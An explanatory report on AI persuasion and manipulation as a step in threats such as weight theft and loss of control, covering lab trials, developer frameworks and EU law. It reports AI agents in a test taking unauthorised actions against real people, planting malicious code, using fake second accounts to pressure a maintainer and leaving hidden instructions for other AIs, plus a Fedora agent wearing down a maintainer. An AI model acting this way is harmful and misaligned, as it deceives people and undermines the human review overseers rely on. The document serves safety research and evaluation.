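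People in one company are also not independent, because they have had the same training and may have the same blind spots. In the extreme case, a story has a 1% chance of convincing everybody and otherwise convinces nobody, so 100 targets are no better for the attacker than one. But differences between people can help the attacker. Suppose ten of the 100 each have a 10% chance of giving in and the other 90 never would. The average is still 1%, but an attacker who knows which ten to approach succeeds about 34% of the time, even with the same reporting. AI systems that are good at drawing information out of people could help an attacker find those ten before persuading anyone.

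### Two maintainers

Two incidents in 2026 show what such an attempt can look like. Both involved open-source software, which anyone can read and propose changes to. In each case, a maintainer, who may be a volunteer or an employee, had to decide whether to accept a change.

In July, AISI tested how well seven models could break into simulated computer networks. It ran the test 122 times, with open internet access and some of the developers' safety filters switched off. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

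Gooding reports in *UK Cyber Test* that the most serious run lasted 34.5 hours. Coincidental search results led the agent to a real project unrelated to the test. The agent proposed a change that looked like a repair but contained malicious code, and used fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it.

A student at the University of Texas at Dallas noticed the code and warned the maintainer. The agent argued with him and, from a second account, claimed to have reviewed the change and found it safe. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) reports that he didn't realise he was arguing with an AI and began to doubt his own conclusion. He then ran the code in an isolated environment with Claude's help and confirmed that it was malicious. The maintainer rejected the change.

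So the agent had to get past the maintainer on this route, and it failed. But it did temporarily influence someone, and we don't know what the maintainer would have done without the student's warning. AISI said that the margin in several cases was narrow and depended on "human vigilance rather than a technical barrier".

The ten runs out of 122 are not a rate at which agents try to manipulate people, because the 19 actions included several that didn't target anyone directly, and most came from one sustained line of activity. Some of the instructions also mistakenly told agents that the intended way in was off limits. The programmer and blogger Willison (2026) found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents attacked real targets when they had open internet access and no such filters. That is a fair criticism of the test, but it doesn't quite explain why an agent with a technical task turned to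 deceiving people. AISI also reports that agents went out of bounds in some runs where their instructions were correct.

In the other case, Adam Williamson of Fedora, a free operating system, found in May that an AI agent had been working through a contributor's account. The agent had reassigned dozens of bug reports to that account, closed others with confident but mistaken explanations, and proposed an incorrect change to Fedora's installer. When a maintainer objected to the change, the agent replied with justifications that, in Williamson's words, "eventually overwhelmed the maintainer into merging the fix".

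According to *An AI Agent Infiltrated Fedora's Bug Tracker and Wreaked Havoc* (Rudra, 2026), the installer's developers reversed that change, but two related ones had already gone out in a release. The earliest suspicious activity Williamson found was seven weeks old.

"Overwhelmed" is Williamson's reading of the exchange. The maintainer may have come to believe that the change was right, or may have stayed doubtful and wanted the argument to end, but the effect on the software is the same either way.

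Williamson found nothing that looked outright malicious, and he couldn't tell who was behind the agent. The account's owner said someone had stolen his login details. One of the installer's developers was still worried. The team had taken the account for an eager newcomer whose answers were a bit odd but always plausible. The developer pointed out that the 2024 attack on XZ, a widely used compression tool, had begun in much the same way, with a newcomer who made harmless changes and slowly earned people's trust.

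One refusal and one acceptance are too few to show how often maintainers give in, but they suggest that an agent's persistence may matter as much as its eloquence. A person who wants to wear down a reviewer has to spend evenings on it, whereas an agent can keep replying with very little effort. It also seems easier to get a mistaken change past a reviewer than a malicious one, because there is less to find.

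### Fifty experts and a coin

Company reviewers increasingly work with an AI agent on their side. According to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), people usually assume that the expert still makes the decisions that matter in such work. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested this assumption in a randomised trial, published as *Who’s Aligned to Whom?* in October 2026.

In the study, 50 professionals, all with experience in working out causes from data, analysed a training case with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. In the case, an imaginary farming cooperative wanted to know whether its paid advice service helped farms, and whether to expand or end it. The analysts had to make four choices with no single right answer, such as whether to count every farm equally or give larger farms more weight. For each choice, a coin flip that the analysts didn't know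 about determined which option the agent would favour. The agent then made the best honest case for that option.

The analysts chose the agent's side 86% of the time. With no influence, they would have done so about half the time. They picked a given option roughly 86% of the time when the agent favoured it and 14% when the agent favoured the alternative, a gap of 72 percentage points. By the bounds from the petition example, between 72% and 86% of the choices depended on the coin. The trial compares agents that favour opposite options, so it doesn't show what the analysts would have chosen with no agent.

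Cornelißen (2026), in *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken*, notes that in 77% of decisions the agent stated its side before the analyst had taken one. So in most cases the agent wasn't overturning a firm view. But when analysts had already taken a side and the agent disagreed, they switched 60% of the time.

When they explained their choices afterwards, 77% of the analysts repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent. *Expert Judgement Can Be Easily Hacked by AI, Anthropic Study Finds* (Wright, 2026) reports that six guessed the study was about AI influence, but none suspected that the agent's opinions had been assigned. If an investigator had later asked the analysts what shaped their decisions, most would not have mentioned the AI.

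The effect on the final recommendation was much smaller. When the agent favoured one of the two policies, analysts were 17 percentage points more likely to recommend it, and a gap that large would occur about 7% of the time if there were no effect. However, the coin flips for the four earlier choices correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations, while always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time. This comes from an exploratory analysis of only 50 people, so the 82% could easily be off by ten points. If it is roughly right, someone could steer a decision without arguing about it directly.

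This result is limited evidence about security. It can't show whether Priya would approve a false request, because the analysts had no strong reason to resist. Both options were defensible, the agent was honest, and deferring to a competent assistant saves time. None of the analysts did anything forbidden. Cornelißen adds that they knew the methods but not the subject, that nearly a third had at most two years' experience, and that 17 had begun before the researchers registered their plan for the analysis.

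It is more worrying for loss of control, where much depends on judgement calls. Reasonable people can often disagree about whether a model's odd behaviour in a test was an accident or a warning. An engineer who leaves such questions to an agent is no longer much of an independent check on it, even if all the agent's arguments are honest.

Expertise seems to help more when there are mistakes to find. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Iqbal, 2026) reports on 20 professionals who did a data-science hiring test with an AI agent while thinking aloud. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. The experts more often broke the task into parts and examined the agent's work. Thinking aloud may have made everyone more careful than usual.

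Feeling alert probably doesn't protect people much. *Why expertise won't protect you from AI's influence* (Requarth, 2026) describes a senior neuroscientist who gets AI feedback on her grant proposals and isn't worried, because her "mind is active". Many of Anthropic's analysts might have said the same, since 52% considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's.

### What the breach statistics count

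Security companies often support the idea that people are the weak link by citing the share of data breaches to which people contributed. That share was 62% in the latest edition of an annual study by the telecoms company Verizon, according to eSecurity Planet's *2026 Verizon DBIR*, and around 60% a year earlier, according to Security Management's *Verizon 2025 DBIR* (2025).

Most of that 62% is probably not persuasion. The security company DomainTools reproduces the breakdown from the 2025 edition:

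| Human element in a breach | Share |
|---|---|
| Misuse of login details | 32% |
| Social actions, such as deceptive messages | 23% |
| Errors | 14% |
| Someone running malicious software | 7% |

The categories overlap, since an attacker may get a password through a deceptive message. But the headline figure also includes cases where an employee sent a file to the wrong address or had a password leaked from another website. The training company NINJIO puts social engineering at 16% of breach patterns in the 2026 edition, about a quarter of the headline figure.

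Software flaws have become the most common way for attackers to get in, starting 31% of breaches, ahead of stolen login details at 13%. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) describes attackers as moving from tricking people to exploiting systems. But people can still be tricked. Fake texts and phone calls succeeded 40% more often than deceptive emails, and an AI system that can hold a conversation is well suited to both.

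These percentages don't show which defence is easiest to overcome, because they count successes and not attempts. Suppose attackers try people 1,000 times and get in 60 times, and try software flaws 100 times and get in 30 times. People then account for two-thirds of the breaches, even though 94% of the attempts on them failed and only 70% of the attempts on software did. The percentages also don't show where defenders could best have stopped the breaches, because if an alert employee had turned the attackers away, some of them would have found a software flaw instead.

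The data also end in October 2025, before the newest models, and come from ordinary organisations. A company guarding valuable model weights may have better software and fewer people with access, and it may face attackers who can take their time.

### Does a capable agent need anyone's help?

A sceptic might say that all this is beside the point, because a sufficiently capable agent can get in through a flaw in the software without asking anyone. The attack on Hugging Face needed no human guidance. Gooding describes another case, a test at Anthropic in which Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software library. Automated scanners had installed the package before anyone intervened, and it ran on 15 real systems. The agent in AISI's test relied partly on people, but it also left hidden instructions for other AI programs to follow. PBS reports a much smaller case, in which an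 assistant booked its user into gym classes weeks further ahead than the rules were supposed to allow.

This objection is strong for the theft of weights. If the software route succeeds 30% of the time, better judgement among employees won't protect the company. But it isn't clear that the software route will keep getting easier. Verizon (2026) said in a press release that AI had cut the time attackers take to exploit known flaws from months to hours. It also expects AI to find many more flaws for defenders to repair, so the outcome depends partly on whether defenders repair them before attackers exploit them.

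People also matter after a break-in. If the invented example also includes an engineer who investigates an alarm and stops half of all attacks in time, whichever route they came by, the risk with bad software and a 10% chance of persuasion falls from 31% to about 16%. If an AI's reassuring summaries then lead her to dismiss most alarms, so that she stops only one attack in ten, the risk rises to 28%. Influence can therefore nearly double the risk even when the attacker gets in without anyone's help. In AISI's own incident, staff began reviewing the agents within minutes of an alert about unusual traffic and had ended every run within an hour.

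This reply is even stronger for loss of control, which by definition involves people failing to direct, correct or stop a system. But an agent would gain little from reassuring engineers if it worked faster than anyone could react, or no longer ran on computers its developers could switch off.

### Several signatures

Serious organisations don't let one person alone approve something dangerous. If three people have to agree, and an AI has a 10% chance of persuading each of them, it persuades all three only 0.1% of the time, a hundredth as often as it would persuade one person.

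Assuming independence also causes the largest error here. Suppose that in 5% of cases the three approvers read the same misleading AI summary, and it convinces them all. The risk is then about 5%, fifty times higher than the multiplication gives. Herdağdelen and colleagues have a similar worry about research in which many experts defer to the same model. In a passage that Wright quotes, they write: "Apparent consensus may then reflect the model's priors rather than independent judgment". In their own check, according to Cornelißen, an agent with no assigned side chose the same five options in 91% of runs. Three teams that consulted it separately would mostly have received the same advice, which suggests that this could happen without anyone planning it.

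An agent can also fake a second opinion, as the one in AISI's test tried to do. A second reviewer adds most when they examine the evidence themselves instead of relying on the first reviewer's approval. The student in effect became another reviewer, and he was useful because he ran the code himself, after reading the discussion had only made him less sure. He had help from Claude, which comes from the same developer as the model behind the attack, so a check can still be useful when both models share a developer.

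### From opinions to breaches

The remaining objection is to the calculation's estimate of the chance of persuading an employee. Moving a stranger's political opinion by ten points, or getting 20 more people in 100 to sign a petition, is weak evidence of whether a trained engineer would hand over a company's most valuable secret. She could lose her job, she has colleagues to ask, and she has probably heard about such attempts.

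This is right about requests that look like what they are, but a good deal of social engineering works by making a request look ordinary. The maintainer in the Fedora case accepted a small repair from a persistent contributor, as maintainers do every week, without deciding to let an unknown agent alter an operating system. To the person being asked, agreeing to such a request seems closer to signing a petition than to betraying an employer.

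That reply makes the laboratory results relevant, but we still can't derive a probability from them. The petition trials measured an average over paid volunteers with nothing to lose, while an attacker needs one success among people whose job includes saying no. Fedora's maintainer gave in and the other one refused, and both were dealing with a stranger in public, not an assistant they had used for a year. If the true chance of persuading someone like Priya is one in 10,000 rather than one in ten, targeting her adds 0.002 percentage points to a software risk of 2%, and the company should spend its money on the software.

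## How do evaluators, developers and laws put the definition to use?

A company that wanted a real figure for someone like Priya, instead of an invented one, would have to measure it. Gausen lists five ways of measuring influence, in rising order of complexity and cost:

| Method | What goes in | What researchers measure | Cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal benchmark | Written requests to influence someone improperly | How often the model refuses | Lowest, since a program can run and score it | Any effect on what people do, believe or feel |
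| Automated multi-turn conversation | A model and a simulated user | When attempts at influence appear, and how often | Low, mostly computing | The same, since there is no person to change |
| Red teaming | Experts who try to make the model misbehave | The worst behaviour they can bring out | Skilled people's time | Effects on people who aren't expecting it |
| Monitoring of real use | Records of users' conversations | Signs of influence, including what users report doing | Access to private data, and ways to protect it | Most of what happens after the chat, and what would have happened without it |
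| Randomised trial | People assigned to conditions by chance | Differences between groups in actions, beliefs or feelings | Highest | Effects that are rare, very slow or too harmful to cause on purpose |

Gausen says the two automated methods are the most common because researchers can run them regularly. PersuSafety, a refusal benchmark that Akbulut and colleagues describe, tests whether models reject unethical persuasion tasks and whether outside pressure changes their response. Refusals are useful because a fraudster whose model refuses has to find another model. But refusals cover only influence that somebody requests. The companion app that brought up its user's lonely evenings could have a perfect refusal score, because the user never asked it to do that.

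Simulated conversations can catch influence that appears only after several turns, but the simulated user is another model and may not behave like a person. When Akbulut and colleagues generated such conversations, their AI used manipulative tactics more often than it did with real people, probably because the simulated participants behaved differently from the real ones. The simulation was therefore misleading about the model's own behaviour, which is the only thing it is supposed to measure.

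Red teaming shows what a model can do under pressure, but not how often it does so. The reaction of an expert looking for manipulation is also poor evidence of how the same messages would affect Vera.

Sharma's study of Claude conversations is an example of monitoring. In an office, the records may also include what the person did, such as an engineer approving a change that an agent recommended, but they don't show whether she would have approved it without the recommendation.

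Paying participants needn't make a trial expensive. At £12 an hour, the usual rate in AISI's persuasion research, paying 2,000 people for 15 minutes each would cost £6,000. A month of short daily conversations, as in Kirk's trial, would cost about £60,000 at the same rate. These figures exclude staff and fees.

Small effects are what make trials large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference *d* between two groups in a yes-or-no outcome, at the usual 5% significance level, researchers need roughly:

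people per group ≈ 16 × p × (1 − p) / d²

Here *p* is the average share of people who say yes. If an AI raises petition signing from 20% to 40%, researchers need about 84 people per group to detect the effect. If it raises signing from 20% to 22%, they need about 6,600.

### Google DeepMind's trial

Akbulut and colleagues combined a randomised trial with an automated analysis of the transcripts. They ran nine studies on public policy, finance and health with 10,101 people: 3,590 in the UK, 3,749 in the US and 2,762 in India. About a third of the participants read one-sided cards, which served as the baseline. The others had at least five exchanges with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal, such as getting them to favour a riskier investment fund. In one condition, the researchers also instructed the model to use specific manipulative tactics, and in the other they instructed it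 not to invent misinformation or deceive anyone.

Participants rated their opinion from 0 to 100 before and after, and then had a chance to act on it. In the policy studies, they could offer to sign a petition or donate part of a bonus. In finance, they could stake a bonus on their chosen investments, and in health, they could give up a bonus for a few days' supply of a supplement. The researchers had invented the charities, funds and supplements, and told participants so afterwards. The trial therefore tested what people believe and do, but not what they feel, apart from some questions about their impressions of the AI.

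Results for one subject were a poor guide to results for the others. Compared with the cards, both versions of the AI changed more people's views on policy and made more people willing to sign a petition, but had no detectable effect on donations. In finance, both changed more people's views and led more people to stake their bonus, but had no detectable effect on requests for professional advice. In health, neither had a detectable effect on actions, and only the version with manipulative instructions reversed more people's preferences than the cards did.

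Participants in India also differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. They were more willing to act in the health and policy studies, even though fewer of them became more convinced. These comparisons pool the conditions, so they may partly reflect how readily people in each country agree to such requests rather than the AI's added effect.

Another AI model then checked every reply in the policy studies for eight manipulative tactics, including appeals to fear or guilt, false promises and false urgency. It found at least one tactic in 30.3% of replies when Gemini was told to manipulate, and in 8.8% when Gemini had only the hidden goal. But the two versions did not differ detectably in how many people changed their views on policy or agreed to act.

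People were less likely to change their beliefs when the AI appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to when it made them doubt their surroundings or disparaged other groups. No tactic was associated with what people did. These are correlations, and the AI may have appealed to fear when someone was already resisting.

Manipulative tactics may still work. In finance, the version with manipulative instructions strengthened more people's views than the other version did, and in health it reversed more. But Akbulut and colleagues didn't count tactics in finance or health, because they had validated their AI judge only on policy conversations. They found that a model's propensity to manipulate doesn't reliably predict its efficacy in changing people.

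### What a test of text leaves open

Suppose a developer retrains a model, and the share of manipulative replies falls from 30% to 9%. A test of the text alone would show a large improvement, although users might still be changing their minds as often as before. The improvement is still worth having if it is wrong to frighten someone like Vera, whatever she decides. Akbulut measures the tactics as well as the results for this reason.

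To estimate how many people a model's manipulation changes, we need both numbers:

people changed = conversations × share with an attempt × extra chance of change per attempt

Suppose two hypothetical models each have a million conversations. The first manipulates in 10% of them, and one attempt in 1,000 changes a person who wouldn't otherwise have changed, for a total of 100 people. The second manipulates in 0.1%, but one attempt in five changes such a person, for a total of 200. Someone who read the transcripts would rate the first model a hundred times worse, though the second changes twice as many people.

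Counting tactics such as guilt and false urgency also misses persuasion that uses none of them. The models in AISI's trials, for example, changed opinions mostly by making many factual claims. The DeepMind trial used only typed conversations, so it can't show whether a voice would be more effective. King says DeepMind plans to study audio, video, images and AI agents.

### How companies class the risk

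Large developers publish frameworks that set out which dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if a model has them. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025. The current version of the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), 3.1, sets the threshold at a model that can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts". The change must also cause additional harm on a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI.

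This is close to Gausen's comparison, with a stated baseline. But DeepMind requires changes in both beliefs and behaviour, doesn't mention feelings, and puts no number on "substantially". It calls the threshold exploratory and says it may change a lot.

DeepMind's framework treats harmful manipulation as misuse, meaning that people use a model to cause harm. A model that reaches a misuse threshold needs safeguards against such use before public release, but not before the company's own staff use it. DeepMind also argues against very costly security for such models, saying that the harm would come relatively slowly and society could defend itself. That reasonably describes propaganda, but not an employee manipulated into approving a transfer of model weights, where the harm may be done within minutes.

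Another part of the framework does cover internal use. It applies to models that are stealthy enough, and aware enough of their situation, that DeepMind can't rule out that they could significantly undermine human control. DeepMind defines stealth as getting round basic oversight mechanisms. That might include talking a supervisor out of a check, but the definition doesn't mention persuasion. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis by a member of the research organisation GovAI, calls this threshold vague and says it is unclear which tests DeepMind would use.

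OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from 2023, tracked persuasion as a separate danger, and the highest level was a model that could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests. OpenAI removed the category in April 2025. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires tracked risks to be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. OpenAI continued to track risks from biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. It said it would address persuasion through rules for how its models behave, limits on using them for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

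OpenAI's explanation was that persuasion didn't meet the criteria. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this unconvincing and argued that the company isn't excused from responding just because society also needs to respond. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a matter for society and regulators.

OpenAI didn't say in its announcement which criterion persuasion failed. It seems unlikely to be "measurable", since trials with tens of thousands of people have measured persuasion. "Instantaneous or irremediable" is more likely, at least for political opinions, because they mostly drift back within months and other people can argue against them in the meantime. But if a model persuades an employee to release its weights, nobody can take the copies back, so persuasion may meet this criterion when it is a step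 in a theft.

About a year later, harmful manipulation returned in a different document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet its legal duties in California and the EU. The framework lists manipulation as one of four systemic risks, alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. OpenAI describes three tiers of severity for each of the other risks but none for manipulation. It also gives no baseline for comparison for manipulation, though it names one for biological and chemical weapons (the tools available in 2021). It says that monitoring after release may address manipulation better than testing before release.

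OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) that it would revise its older framework. The plans it described covered monitoring, alignment and security, but not persuasion.

In 2024, Anthropic acknowledged the risks of highly persuasive models but said it didn't understand the ability well enough to make commitments about it. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose version 3.4 took effect in July, relies on regular risk reports, a safety roadmap and recommendations for the whole industry. A report on a model's overall risk could treat influence as one step in an argument about sabotage or theft, which a pass mark for persuasion can't do. However, agreeing to write such reports doesn't by itself commit a developer to measuring influence.

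Developers can use the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must assess the same four risks that OpenAI lists. The Code describes harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of people's behaviour or beliefs, aimed at large populations or at decision-makers with a lot at stake. OpenAI's description mentions only behaviour, and its examples are influence operations, election interference and other campaigns to manipulate public opinion. Manipulating a minister who is deciding whether to restrict an AI system fits the Code's description much better than it fits OpenAI's examples.

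### What the law adds to the comparison

Long before there were chatbots, European law compared people's decisions with what they would otherwise have decided. Under the EU's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices, a trader breaks the law by misleading or pressuring consumers in a way that causes, or is likely to cause, them to make a "transactional decision" they would not have made otherwise. Such decisions include buying something and keeping a subscription.

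Article 5 of the AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, uses almost the same comparison. It bans AI systems that use certain techniques to distort people's behaviour, so that they take a decision they would not otherwise have taken. Both laws add conditions that Gausen's definition doesn't have:

| | Gausen's definition | Consumer law | AI Act, ban on manipulative techniques |
|---|---|---|---|
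| What changes | An action, belief or feeling | A decision about a purchase or contract | Any decision |
| Method | Any | Misleading, aggressive or otherwise unfair | Subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive |
| Effect on judgement | None required | Under the general rule, the practice noticeably impairs an informed decision | The technique noticeably impairs an informed decision |
| Harm | None required | None beyond the decision | Significant harm, or a reasonable likelihood of it |
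| Whose decision | The actual person's | Usually the average consumer's | A person's or a group's |

If a companion app falsely tells a lonely user that it will suffer unless he buys the paid version, and he buys it, a consumer authority may have a case. The AI Act's ban probably wouldn't apply, because the price of a subscription is hardly significant harm. If he becomes miserable but buys nothing and makes no other decision, the app has influenced him in Gausen's sense, but neither consumer law nor the ban clearly covers it.

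An AI that frightens Vera into an operation she badly needs may have impaired her judgement, but if the operation was always likely to do her good, Article 5's condition of significant harm isn't met. In Priya's case the harm falls on other people, which also counts under Article 5. The article covers techniques that distort behaviour even if that wasn't the objective, so a company couldn't avoid the ban simply by showing that it had a different aim.

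A separate ban in Article 5 protects people who are vulnerable because of their age, a disability or their social or economic situation. It requires distorted behaviour and significant harm, but does not mention a decision the person would not otherwise have taken.

Neither law requires a randomised trial. The recitals to the 2005 directive say that the average-consumer test is not a statistical one, and leave courts to judge how such a person would typically react. A trial could still be useful evidence, since it would show how several thousand actual consumers reacted. It would be weaker evidence about harm. As Akbulut and colleagues point out, researchers can't ethically cause significant harm in order to measure it, so their own definition of a harmful outcome includes much smaller effects.

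### Who should test a shared step, and against what threshold?

If influence is a step in several threats, the acceptable amount of it depends on the other steps. In the invented example of weight theft, an AI reaches the right employee with probability 0.5, and her action leads to the weights with probability 0.4. Suppose the company will accept a 1% risk from this route. Then the chance *p* that the AI persuades her has to satisfy:

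0.5 × p × 0.4 ≤ 0.01, so p ≤ 0.05

If a second key cuts the probability of the last step from 0.4 to 0.04, the limit on *p* rises to 0.5. The same model could therefore be too persuasive for a company without the second key and acceptable at a company with it. OpenAI's old threshold of convincing almost anyone would not help either company, because a model that persuaded one engineer in 20 would fall far below it and still reach the first company's limit.

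A company could test a limit of 5% with drills. If *n* people with the relevant access receive a realistic false request and all of them refuse, the company can be about 95% confident that the true compliance rate is below 3/*n*. Sixty refusals would be enough to show that the rate is below 5%. Showing that it is below one in 10,000 would take refusals from 30,000 people, far more than should have access to a model's weights.

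A separate category for manipulation, like DeepMind's, makes someone responsible for it. It also covers harm that doesn't involve any other threat, such as mass political persuasion. DeepMind has published the materials for its trial, so other developers could run the same test and compare results. But DeepMind found that success in finance didn't predict success in health, which is another reason not to rely on one general score.

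The alternative is to test influence within each threat. OpenAI's tiers for loss of control already do some of this, since one example of the middle tier is a model that can insert flaws that expert reviewers miss. A team working on that threat can test the model with real reviewers and set a limit that suits the company's other defences. But security teams seldom run psychological experiments and may assume that somebody else is measuring influence. Attachment would be especially easy to neglect, because it takes a month-long trial to detect and matters only indirectly to any one threat.

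OpenAI's preference for monitoring makes most sense for influence operations. Their effect depends on who uses the model, at what scale and whether anyone listens, and a developer can't see any of that before release. Monitoring is much less useful against a single irreversible action, and a developer can't monitor a model that other people have downloaded. The second limit matters because AISI made a small downloadable model about as persuasive as a much larger commercial one.

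Outside testers such as AISI have no product to sell and can run the same trial on several companies' models. DeepMind commits only to involving outside experts "as needed", which the GovAI analysis criticises. But the engineers most exposed to a misaligned model work inside the company that built it, often with versions that outsiders haven't seen. An institute could design the test and check the results, but the company would have to let it study its staff.

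It seems best to split the testing. Developers and public institutes can test models for mass persuasion and attachment before and after release. The teams responsible for security and loss of control can test whether a model can sway the people who guard it, before those people start working with it. The EU Code allows for both kinds of test because it lists harmful manipulation as a risk, and the ability to manipulate, persuade or deceive as a capability that can contribute to other risks. But it leaves developers to set their own thresholds, and OpenAI has not yet set one for manipulation.
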